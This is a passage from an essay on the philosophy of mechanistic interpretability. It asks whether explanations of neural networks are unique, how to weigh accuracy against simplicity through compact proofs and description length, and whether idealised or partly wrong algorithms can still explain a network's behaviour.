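Someone could reply that the network's internal structure determines which explanation is right, even if our tests don't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its *ur-explanation*. This is the idealised account of what the network does on a given range of inputs, in terms of the internal structures it has learned. A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation at every layer, not only in the final output. They also claim that the ur-explanation is unique.

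Their argument adapts the *no miracles argument* from the philosophy of science, which is associated with Hilary Putnam. Scientific theories accurately predict things nobody has observed yet, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. It is more sensible to conclude that they are roughly true and that the things they mention, such as electrons, exist.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. They first argue that neural networks make accurate predictions on new data, which would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world, so the networks contain real representations and computations for researchers to discover. They then consider an explanation that predicts a network's activations at each layer, where those activations behave like representations under intervention. They argue that it would again be a miracle if this explanation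 were badly wrong, so it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

Even if we accept both steps, they show only that an ur-explanation exists and that successful explanations resemble it. The conclusion also includes uniqueness, which neither step supports. Success can't establish uniqueness, because two different theories can be equally successful. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions.

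The claim is trivially true in one sense, because for any input the network carries out one particular sequence of multiplications and additions. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a record of these steps is rarely a *good* explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Uniqueness is only interesting for short accounts that leave things out, and there may be many ways to do that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do with it.

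The XOR results count against the second step. The two readings of the output neuron both predict every neuron's value (as a 0 or a 1) on every ordinary input, but at least one of them is wrong about what happens after a swap. Passing a test is weak evidence for an explanation if a conflicting explanation passes it too. The results don't refute the first step, because the test may be too weak to tell which explanation is right.

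Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that their argument is about networks that succeed on *new* data. XOR has only four inputs, and the network saw versions of all four in training, so its success needs no deep explanation. That is a reasonable limit on what the XOR results prove. But they would still need a reason to think that the number of explanations falls to one in networks that do generalise. Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

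### Two accounts of how networks multiply in a group

Researchers have had a dispute of this kind over networks trained to multiply elements of a *group*. A group is a collection of operations in which carrying out one after another always gives an operation in the same collection. The shuffles of a pack of cards form a group. The network receives two elements and must output their product. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained such networks in terms of *representations*, which replace each element with a matrix, or grid of numbers. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained them in terms of *cosets*, which are sets of elements that share a certain property.

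Three cards, which can be shuffled in six ways, are enough to show the difference. Suppose the first shuffle swaps the cards in positions 1 and 2, and the second swaps those in positions 2 and 3. Done in that order, they move the card in position 1 to position 3, the card in position 2 to position 1, and the card in position 3 to position 2.

- **With representations.** Write each shuffle as a three-by-three grid, with a 1 wherever a card moves from one position to another and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the two grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle. Then compare this with the grids of all six shuffles and count the 1s that coincide. The right answer scores 3, and the other five score 1 or 0.
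- **With cosets.** The first shuffle is one of those that move position 1 to position 2. The second is one of those that move position 2 to position 3. The combination must therefore move position 1 to position 3, and only two of the six shuffles do. Tracking the card in position 2 in the same way leaves only one.

Multiplying the grids involves the same reasoning as the coset method. To work out whether the combined shuffle moves a card from position 1 to position 3, we go through every position the card could occupy in between. For position 2, we multiply the entry for "1 to 2" in the first grid by the entry for "2 to 3" in the second, which checks the same two facts as the coset method. A researcher who found this multiplication in a network could accurately describe it as either method.

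This toy case doesn't show that the published accounts agree, because those accounts made more specific claims about how the networks work. In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues re-examined the problem in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. The title suggests that they wanted to find an account that covers both earlier ones and check it by a stricter method, rather than simply choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *Evaluating Explanations* that both accounts had seemed to be valid explanations of the same model, even though the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other. (Jaburi worked on both papers.) Without agreed criteria, they say, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences.

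Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict and control a network can use any explanation that allows this. But the readings of the XOR network were equally good only until someone tried a swap that told them apart. If several explanations have passed every test so far, anyone who wants to predict new cases needs some other reason to choose among them.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

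Accuracy can't be the only reason to choose one algorithm over another, because a complete copy of the network would always score best. The copy gives the right output after every intervention, but it is as hard to read as the original. Any sensible criterion also has to reward simplicity.

Wu's team verified their explanation with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network is right at least a certain share of the time. An explanation is better if this guaranteed share is higher and if the proof is shorter, meaning that it takes fewer arithmetic operations to check.

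They tested the method on 151 tiny transformers that receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. The explanation is that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it gives weight to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a number that is 10 larger than another gets over 200,000 times as much weight.

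The most obvious proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) lists and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy without using the explanation, but it takes about 141 trillion operations.

A shorter proof uses the structure of the network. Suppose the list is 7, 50, 23, 31. The largest number is 50, and the last number, 31, has a special role in how the head sets its weights. Because the head takes a weighted average, having both 7 and 23 on the list can't do more harm than having only the worse of the two. So if the network is right on all the lists that contain 50, 31 and at most one of the others, it is also right on this one. The proof therefore only needs to check combinations of three numbers, and there are at most 64³ of these, or about 262,000.

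Even shorter proofs handle only two numbers at a time. They have to rely on the explanation, for example by treating all numbers well below the largest as equally harmless. They assume that whatever the explanation doesn't cover is as harmful as possible. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation, except that the unexplained parts take their worst possible values instead of zeros or averages.

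| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Three numbers at a time | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Two at a time, with a correction | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Two at a time, without the correction | 34.9% | 2 million |

The last two rows show how much a little understanding can improve a guarantee. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number y. If y is low, the parts are 0 and 10, and if y is high, they are 10 and 0, so the lead is always 10. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives a lower bound of 0 + 0 = 0, because it combines a low y in one part with a high y in the other. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can move its average for each y into the first part before taking the worst case, which raises the bound to 10.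 Corrections of this kind double the guaranteed accuracy in the table with about the same amount of computation.

Proofs also seem to guarantee more when their assumptions are more faithful to the network. Some of them assume that the head's weights follow a single pattern, in which only the size of each number matters. This is nearly true of all 151 networks, but the fit is closer in some than in others. Where it was closer, proofs of the same length generally guaranteed a higher accuracy. The relationship was only moderate, and in the clearest case the closeness of the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

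This method improves on the faithfulness scores discussed so far because an explanation can't benefit from a lucky choice of test cases. If the explanation is wrong about part of the network, the proof has to assume the worst-case error there, which weakens the guarantee. An unrestricted alignment map wouldn't help either, because it could amount to an enormous lookup table, and checking that would make the proof very long.

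But the method has serious limits. Small errors add up quickly if the proof has to assume the worst about each one. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the head's matrices separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate in real networks. If so, a good explanation of a large network may produce no useful guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that nobody yet knows how to apply the method to much larger models. The method can't help with XOR either, because running the network on all four inputs is already a very short proof.

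Comparing explanations by accuracy and proof length doesn't always show which is better. If one gives 95% accuracy in 34 million operations and another gives 70% in 2 million, the first is more accurate but the second has a shorter proof. Researchers can reject an explanation that is worse in both respects, but otherwise they have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof.

### Counting bits

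*Description length*, the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write something down, puts accuracy and simplicity on the same scale. The total for an explanation of a network's behaviour is the number of bits needed to state the algorithm plus the number needed to list the cases it gets wrong. By this measure, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total.

Suppose a network answers yes or no to each of 1,024 inputs. A table of its answers takes 1,024 bits. It takes 10 bits to name one input, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so each exception costs 10 bits. (The few extra bits needed to state the number of exceptions hardly affect the comparison.)

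| Algorithm | Bits to state it | Exceptions | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 20 | 200 | 300 |
| Medium | 250 | 2 | 20 | 270 |
| Long | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The medium algorithm comes out best, although the long one always matches the network. The short algorithm agrees with the network on 98% of inputs and the medium one on 99.8%, but we can't tell from either percentage which is the better explanation. The same calculation works for interchange interventions if we count mismatches as the exceptions.

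An algorithm with a small error rate can give the shortest total description when the explanation covers few cases, but it loses that advantage when there are many. With about a million inputs (2²⁰) and the same error rates, the short algorithm has 20,480 exceptions and the medium one has 2,048, and each exception now takes 20 bits to record. Their totals rise to about 410,000 and 41,000 bits, while the long algorithm still needs only 400.

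The totals also depend on the language used to write the algorithm. If the language has only AND, OR and NOT, the first XOR formula uses four operations and the second uses five, so the first is simpler. If it also has single gates for "not both" and "neither", each formula needs three gates, so they tie. As we saw, the two formulas make the same claim about the network, so any difference in their totals comes from notation. This matters less when the difference is thousands of bits, but a tie-breaker is supposed to help in close cases.

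Méloux and colleagues are sceptical for a similar reason. They ask whether we should dismiss an explanation because it has one more component than an entirely different one. They also report that neither simplicity nor sparsity (leaving out as much of the network as possible) singled out one explanation in their experiments.

Still, some ways of measuring simplicity are better than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Researchers usually judge the simplicity of the result by how few features are active at once. Citing earlier work led by Ayonrinde, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that using description length instead gave a principled way to choose how long the list should be and made the explanation unique. Unique means that one explanation scores best on the chosen measure, which doesn't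 prove that it is the true one.

### Other virtues

Scientists consider more than accuracy and simplicity when choosing between theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect about a dozen *explanatory virtues* from the philosophy of science. They define these as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and give formulas for most of them.

One is *co-explanation*, which is how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than for each one separately. For observations x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

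log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | explanation) / ( P(x₁ | explanation) × P(x₂ | explanation) × … ) ]

where P is the probability that the explanation gives to what people observed. Suppose we swap a variable in two sentences, and the answer changes in both. One explanation gives each change a probability of ½ and treats them as unrelated, so it gives both together a probability of ¼. Another also gives each a probability of ½, but attributes them to a shared component, so that either both happen or neither does. It gives both together a probability of ½. The ratio is 1 for the first explanation and 2 for the second, so the second gains one bit (using logarithms to base 2).

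Another virtue, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is being *hard to vary*. An explanation is easy to vary if people can adjust it to fit any result. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula, an explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability of the observations given the explanation. This is description length again with the sign reversed, provided that people measure complexity in bits, because the negative logarithm of a probability is the number of bits needed to record the observations with the explanation's help. It also shows what is wrong with patching an algorithm. An exception for one input takes about as many bits to state as it saves, so it gains nothing, whereas a change that corrects a hundred inputs at once can be worth making.

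But we can't use being hard to vary to choose between two very different algorithms, because the formula only compares an explanation with close variants of itself. The representation and coset accounts of group multiplication could both be hard to vary.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated four approaches to interpretability by these virtues and found that circuit explanations based on causal abstraction did well on accuracy and on making testable predictions. These explanations did badly on accounting for several behaviours with the same parts and on appealing to general laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi considered compact proofs promising because the method takes many of the virtues into account.

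The list gives researchers better questions, but no way to weigh the answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that accuracy may conflict with simplicity, and say we should then look for the best trade-off. A more basic problem is whether simplicity makes an explanation of a *network* more likely to be true. Training rewards a network for good outputs, not for using a method that people can write down briefly. A network may really contain a redundant check like the one in the third XOR formula. If it does, the simplest explanation is wrong about the network, and the best reason to prefer it is that it is easier to use.

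### Comparing networks with each other

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, from 2026, starts from the XOR results. Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, rather than which algorithm a network uses. People might be able to answer this without knowing what the algorithm is. The guiding principle is that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

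Nobody can list all those networks, so the test uses a sample. It makes variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit for the task, since this shouldn't affect the explanation. If networks 1 and 2 use the same algorithm, the activations of a variant of network 1 should be about as likely to be closer to network 2's as to network 1's. If they use different algorithms, the variant's activations should nearly always be closer to network 1's. The score, called *congruity*, is near 1 if the test can't distinguish the networks and near 0 if it always can.

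The first experiment used networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. There were 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. So congruity seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are the same.

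The second experiment used the task of naming the indirect object. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters appeared equivalent to one with 160 million. If that is right, researchers could study the small model and apply the explanation to the large one.

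To help choose between two algorithms, researchers could build networks known to use each one and see which ones the unexplained network resembles. But to make variants of a network, they first have to decide which components lie outside its circuit, and the first XOR network had 85 perfect circuits. A neuron that one circuit leaves out may be essential to another, so altering it could change the algorithm that the variants are supposed to share.

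## Can a description that is partly wrong still explain?

Anyone who prefers a simple algorithm with a few mismatches to a complicated one with none accepts an explanation that is partly false. Scientists routinely accept such explanations. Physics textbooks explain motion using frictionless surfaces, and the behavior of gases using molecules that take up no space, although neither exists. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about why explanations like these work.

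### Two ways of being inexact

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximation from idealisation, which people often confuse. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the thing under study. An *idealisation* is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe that thing.

His example is a body of mass 1 that falls through air. Gravity adds g to its speed every second, and friction takes away an amount proportional to the speed:

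dv/dt = g − kv

If the body starts from rest, its speed after t seconds is

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

At first, nearly all of this comes from the first term, so v = gt is a good approximation. We can turn it into an idealisation by imagining a second body that falls in a vacuum, where v = gt is exactly right. Norton calls this step *promotion*. In the reverse step, *demotion*, we discard the vacuum and keep only the formula.

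These figures use g = 9.8 and k = 0.1, in metres and seconds. The last column also includes the second term of the series.

| Time | True speed | gt | gt − gkt²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 9.33 | 9.80 | 9.31 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 98.0 | 49.0 |
| 20 | 84.7 | 196.0 | 0 |

A formula can get closer to the right number without giving a better account of what is happening. The longer formula is closer to the true speed in every row. After 20 seconds it is off by about 85, while gt is off by about 111. But it has the body standing still in mid-air at that moment, because it calculates friction as if the body were moving at gt.

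An idealization can always be demoted to an approximation, but promoting an approximation to an idealization can fail. A large colony of bacteria grows almost exactly according to an exponential law, and the larger the colony, the better the law fits. But the law doesn't fit an infinite colony at all, because it then reduces to infinity equals infinity. In another of Norton's cases, a ball of radius 1 stretches in one direction without limit, and the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ball itself approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2, so using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for very long balls would give a figure about 15% too low.

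A simplified algorithm offered as an explanation of a network is an idealisation, because it has its own variables and rules and can run without the network. Researchers can demote it by keeping its predictions and dropping any claim about the network's insides. Norton describes a similar choice about the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Antirealists treat the theory as an inexact description that refers to nothing, while realists treat it as an idealisation in which "caloric" referred to what we now call heat, in situations where heat and work don't turn into each other. A researcher who claims that B₁ is in two particular neurons is making a realist claim, and needs more evidence than one who only predicts outputs.

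Norton sets no limit on how inexact a description may be, since a 10% error can be fine for one purpose and terrible for another. Which properties matter also depends on the purpose. A clay brick is a good stand-in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not whether it floats.

### What a falsehood can contribute

The formula v = gt gives a falling body's speed after one second as 9.8 m/s, but the true speed is 9.33 m/s. Niiniluoto (2018), in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, points out that such explanations break two traditional rules: the premises must be true, and the fact to be explained must follow from them. Carl Hempel and Karl Popper dealt with the second problem by allowing approximate explanations, which imply something close to the fact. Rewording the premise can solve the first problem, because "If there were no air, the speed would be gt" is true even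 of a body that falls through air. Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, argues that stating the limits within which a claim holds can also solve it. For example, it is true that the speed stays within 1% of gt for the first tenth of a second.

This shows how an idealised explanation can avoid being false, but not why anyone would want to use an imaginary system. *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization* (Strevens, 2017) argues that a deliberate falsehood can be used to show what doesn't matter. Boyle's law states that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays the same at a fixed temperature. The usual explanation treats the molecules as points, which never collide. Real molecules collide constantly, and leaving the collisions out is a way to show that they contribute nothing to the explanation of the law.

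On this view, an idealisation may distort only "details that do not matter to the explanatory target", as Strevens puts it in a passage quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. Whether a detail matters depends on the question. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, credits Strevens with the point that collisions between molecules make a big difference to how fast a gas spreads from an open container. Counting the collisions wouldn't tell us whether we could ignore them, because there are just as many when we ask a question to which they make no difference.

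Catherine Elgin goes further in *True Enough* (2017), arguing that understanding can include outright falsehoods, provided they display a feature that the real thing shares and that matters to the inquiry. A paint sample, for example, shows a wall's colour even though it is otherwise nothing like a wall. Angela Potochnik also thinks that departures from the truth benefit explanations. In her view, scientists try to grasp patterns of cause and effect that are simple enough for people to understand. They may ignore even important influences outside the pattern that interests them, but the pattern itself has to be real.

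Doyle, Egan and colleagues describe the ideal gas law as the central case in this dispute and complain that confusion about the science has made the dispute harder to settle. The disagreement matters less for the study of networks than one might expect. Strevens requires the model to be right about what makes a difference, Elgin requires a shared feature, and Potochnik requires a real pattern, so each of them would reject an algorithm that matched a network's outputs by luck.

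Philosophers also disagree about whether adding the missing details would improve an explanation. Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, use the term "de-idealization thesis" for the view that a model explains only if making it more realistic would make it explain better. They argue that an idealised model can instead be useful as a comparison case, because its differences from the real system show what is special about that system. The vacuum is such a comparison case for the falling body, and the gap between 98 and 61.9 after ten seconds measures the effect of the air.

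### When the false part is doing the work

Strevens's condition assumes that we can separate the false parts of a model from the parts that explain. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Collin Rice argues that this is often impossible because the distortions affect the whole model, including the parts that matter to the explanation.

The small network that scored 81.25% earlier is an example. The algorithm leaves out the small trace of the other input that each neuron carries. Without these traces, which look like harmless noise, the sum for two 1s would be 0.95, below the threshold of 1, and the network would output no. The algorithm gets all four answers right, but it omits something the network's only yes depends on, so it fails Strevens's condition even as an explanation of that answer.

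Rice believes that thoroughly distorted models can still explain, because systems that differ in almost every detail can share the same large-scale behaviour. That may justify using one model for many fluids, but it is less helpful here. Every network that solves this task gives the same four answers, and the algorithm was supposed to explain how this particular network produces them.

### Do the parts have to correspond?

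A stricter tradition holds that a model explains a phenomenon only if it describes the mechanism behind it. In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver required that the model's variables correspond to components, activities or other features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those features.

Kaplan and Craver's targets included a well-known formula about finger movements. When people wag both index fingers in alternation, faster and faster, the fingers suddenly start moving in step. The formula predicts this switch accurately. But none of its variables stands for any part of the brain or body that produces the switch, so Kaplan and Craver concluded that the formula describes the switch without explaining it.

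*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability aims at mechanistic explanations of this kind. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza writes that anyone who explains a task this way by dividing it into functions has to show that something in the system performs each one, even if they can only infer that the component exists. One of Rabiza's examples is a 2021 OpenAI project on the neurons that detect curves in an image-recognition network. The researchers worked out an algorithm for these neurons and then built it into a new network from scratch.

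Causal abstraction is close to a formal version of the correspondence requirement. It uses an alignment map to match the variables and interchange interventions to test the dependencies. But Kaplan and Craver's two conditions don't specify how exact the correspondence has to be, so they don't settle whether an algorithm that scores below 100% corresponds closely enough.

The requirement also allows more than one correct way to divide up a network. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study mechanisms inside other mechanisms, from ecosystems down to molecules, and that no single level is the real one. They recommend judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Researchers can therefore choose which level to describe, but the components they describe there must be real.

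The requirement also does not mean that more detail is always better. In *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016), Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves things out. For instance, an explanation of how neurons in general send signals omits whatever is peculiar to each neuron. They treat this kind of abstraction as part of finding the mechanism, because it picks out the components and causal powers that produce the general phenomenon.

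This is a good defence of leaving things out, but it doesn't cover getting things wrong. The pair-equality algorithm abstracts from the hand-built network by skipping its second hidden layer, and every prediction remains correct. But with an algorithm that runs, it is harder to leave out something that matters without also saying something false. When a body falls through air, "gravity pulls the body down" is true even though it leaves out the air, but "the speed is gt" is false because it assumes that nothing except gravity acts on the body. An algorithm always produces a definite output, so it too assumes that whatever it leaves out has no effect. A mismatch after an interchange intervention is therefore an error, whatever the researcher intended to omit.

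### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks such errors are a reason to stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes settings and to use models that people can read instead. In a 2019 paper, she argued that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. She added that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, so people can't trust the explanation or the model.

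The hand-built pair-equality network is a counterexample to the claim that a perfect explanation would equal the model, since its algorithm is exact but much smaller than the network. Rudin could answer that we should then use the algorithm and throw the network away. That is good advice for a network with a single task, but it doesn't help much with a language model, where an algorithm for naming the indirect object covers a tiny part of what the model does.

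Her point about the 10% is harder to answer. The ideal gas law is also wrong about real gases, but physicists trust it because they know roughly when it fails. Similarly, the equation for the falling body shows that gt becomes less accurate the longer the body falls. But someone who receives an explanation of a refused loan usually can't tell whether it is among the 90% that are right or the 10% that are wrong.

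*SIDEs* (2024) also argues that the difference between a deceptive explanation and a good idealisation lies in whether there are established norms and practices for a model's limitations and for the contexts in which people may use it. Falsity can't separate the two, since both are false. The paper applies a Strevens-like standard to two popular methods and finds that both often fail as idealisations. One method scores how much each feature of the input counted towards a decision, and the other describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision.

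Rudin also warns that a simple model can predict another model's outputs well while using different information. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model depended on race, which ProPublica took as evidence of racial bias in COMPAS. Rudin replied that COMPAS might depend on age and criminal history in ways that the simple model couldn't capture, and that including race could have improved the simple model's fit because race correlates with both. Kaplan and Craver's requirement that each variable correspond to something inside the system guards against this mistake.

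### One network, two algorithms

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that treats one unequal pair as equal. The simpler explanation of this network is less accurate.

Suppose there are ten objects, numbered 0 to 9, and therefore 10,000 possible inputs of four objects each. The network compares both pairs correctly, except that when the second pair is 3 followed by 8, it enters the state it normally has for equal objects. It therefore gives the wrong answer to all 100 inputs that end in 3, 8. On 5, 5, 3, 8, for example, it outputs "yes" instead of "no". The simple algorithm agrees with the network on 99% of inputs. Its IIA is also 99%, because whichever variable we swap, the second pair that determines the output is 3, 8 in one case out of a hundred.

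A patched algorithm has the same exception built into B₂, and it scores 100% on both measures.

Which algorithm explains better depends on what we ask. If we ask why the network outputs "no" on 5, 5, 2, 4, we can answer from the simple algorithm that the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The exception plays no part, so Strevens's condition allows us to ignore it. If we ask why the network outputs "yes" on 5, 5, 3, 8, the exception is the whole answer, and the simple algorithm predicts the wrong output. In *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, Currie objects that Potochnik's account underestimates explanations of particular cases, and someone may well want such an explanation for a single wrong answer.

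### The argument from misrepresentation

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest a reason to prefer the simple algorithm even though it is less accurate. The reason comes from the theory of representation, which is about what makes an internal state stand for something. On the account they use, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property, as a thermometer can show the wrong temperature.

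According to the simple algorithm, B₂ stands for "the second pair match". On an input that ends in 3, 8, the network is in the state for a matching pair although the objects differ. It is natural to say that the network *misrepresents* them as the same and therefore answers wrongly. We can't say this with the patched algorithm, where B₂ stands for "the second pair match, or are 3 followed by 8". That is true of 3, 8, so the network has represented its input correctly but still answered wrongly. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the possibility of misrepresentation seems to depend on giving some algorithms priority over others that may be more accurate.

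They mention two things that could justify this priority. The network might be part of a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, in which case the simple algorithm is an ideal that the system pulls the network towards. Or people might generally make better predictions when they ascribe simpler algorithms to a network.

The argument explains the use of the word "wrong". An engineer who finds the exception will probably call it a bug, meaning a departure from what the network is supposed to compute. The simple algorithm then serves as the kind of comparison case that Jebeile and Kennedy describe, since the network's error is visible only when the two are compared.

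But the third condition gives no reason to choose the simple algorithm, because misrepresentation is possible under the patched one too. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate misrepresentation with an algorithm that is running exactly as designed. Both faces are smiling, an experimenter forces B₂ to 0, and B₂ now wrongly indicates that the expressions differ. The same kind of intervention works on the patched algorithm. If an experimenter forces its B₂ to 1 when the second pair is 2, 4, B₂ wrongly indicates that the pair either matches or is 3, 8. We need the simple algorithm only if we want to say that the network makes mistakes without such an intervention.

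Even then, the simple algorithm doesn't explain the mistake by itself. It gives us the standard by which "yes" is the wrong answer for 5, 5, 3, 8. To explain how the network reached that answer, we also need the patch, which is the fact that 3 followed by 8 puts the network in its state for equal pairs.

Simplicity doesn't help much to distinguish the simple algorithm from the patched one either. The shortest description of the simple algorithm's errors is "whenever the second pair is 3, 8", which is almost the same as the note in the patched algorithm. Predictions about new objects don't distinguish them, because if someone adds an eleventh object, both algorithms predict that the network will compare it correctly.

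### What would defeat the argument

Philosophers call this difficulty the *disjunction problem*. A frog snaps at flies and also at small pellets thrown past it. We can say that it mistakes pellets for flies or that it correctly detects flies-or-pellets, and its behaviour is the same either way. To call something an error, we need a standard that doesn't come from the behaviour itself.

In a network, the obvious place to look for a pull towards the simple algorithm is training. If the training examples labelled 3, 8 as unequal and more training removes the network's error on that pair, the pull is real, which supports the simple algorithm. If somebody mislabelled the examples and marked 3, 8 as equal every time, the network has learned what training rewarded, and further training would preserve the exception. The designers may still call the exception a mistake, since it isn't what they wanted,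 but the pull is towards the patched algorithm, which includes it. If nobody trains the network any more and nothing around it reacts to wrong answers, there is no pull in either direction.

The argument also fails if the exception is part of a pattern. Perhaps the network treats any two objects as equal if its internal descriptions of them are close enough, and 3 and 8 are the only close pair among the ten. In that case the network is a reliable detector of *similar* objects, and neither algorithm describes it well. Unlike the other two, this third account predicts that the network will confuse other objects that resemble each other. Experimenters could test this by adding an eleventh object that looks a lot like 5.

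Another danger is that anyone can defend a bad algorithm by calling its failures misrepresentations by the network. Someone who excuses one mismatch in a hundred this way could also excuse thirty. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss the same problem in the study of human language. Linguists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, which also depends on things like memory and attention. A speaker who loses track of a very long sentence may still know the grammar. Millière and Buckner think the distinction may also apply to language models, so some errors needn't mean that an ability is missing. But they warn that a claim about limits on performance needs independent evidence, because otherwise a theorist can invoke it whenever the theory fails. They add that researchers rarely provide such evidence even for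 people.

In the example, an experimenter could get this kind of evidence by intervening further upstream. If the network's description of object 3 is slightly garbled, the experimenter could replace it with a clean one and change nothing else. If the network then gets 3, 8 right, its comparison of the two objects was working as the simple algorithm describes, and the fault was in the comparison's input. If the error remains, the exception is probably in the comparison itself, and the patched algorithm is the better account of that part.

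### Approximate abstraction as genuine explanation

Millière and Buckner accept that an explanation can be genuine without being exact. They say that research on large language models aims in practice for approximate abstraction, and uses IIA to measure how close it comes. In their view, this can give a readable explanation that still reflects the network's causal structure, with a degree of faithfulness "suitable for genuine explanation". They don't give a figure for that degree or argue for the claim at length.

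The philosophers discussed above give some support to the view that a partly wrong description can still explain, but their conditions don't concern the size of the score. The simple pair-equality algorithm, at 99%, explains the network's correct answers because the exception has nothing to do with them. The algorithm that scored 81.25% fails to explain even a correct answer, because it leaves out the traces that produce that answer. It would still fail if those traces were reduced to almost nothing and the sum for two 1s stayed just above the threshold, as long as the network still needed the traces to exceed the threshold.

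Millière and Buckner review an experiment that shows what an approximate explanation looks like in a trained language model. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues studied models that had learned from texts about pouring liquids between beakers. They combined parts of a model's activity on two texts, one in which someone empties the first beaker and one in which someone empties the second. The combination matched no real text, but it should have represented both beakers as empty. The model's continuations were consistent with two empty beakers more often than when it worked from either text alone, though not always. The same procedure found nothing in a similar network with random weights.

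The hypothesis that the model tracks which beakers are empty explains why its continuations shifted in the predicted direction, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence. It doesn't explain the continuations that still treated an empty beaker as full. Explaining those would require finding out what else in the model was affecting the output.

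## Does it matter where the description fails?

One network treats 3 followed by 8 as an equal pair. The simple algorithm for that network scored 99%, and we knew exactly which inputs it failed on. Someone who tests a trained network usually gets only the score. Very different networks can produce the same score, and whether the algorithm explains them depends on which inputs it fails on.

### What a score of 81% can mean

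Suppose an algorithm describes a network correctly on 90% of inputs, and an interchange works only when both the base and the source are among those inputs. This happens for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, so the IIA is 81%. Likewise, an IIA of 50% could come from an algorithm that is correct on about 71% of inputs.

IIA doesn't always fall this fast. The exception for 3, 8 covers 1% of inputs and lowers IIA by only 1%. Chance matches also raise the score. If half of the swaps that involve a badly described input gave the right answer anyway, the 81% would become 90.5%.

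When failures are concentrated like this, the algorithm is right about every swap among 900 of 1,000 inputs. If the failures were scattered instead, so that each pair of inputs passed independently with a probability of 81%, the largest set without a failure would contain only about 40 inputs.

If the failures are scattered, we can cite the algorithm to explain why the network usually responds to swaps as it does, but we can't tell whether a particular case belongs to the 81% or the 19%. Failures that look random may also follow a pattern that nobody has spotted, since a trained network's weights are fixed and repeating a swap gives the same result.

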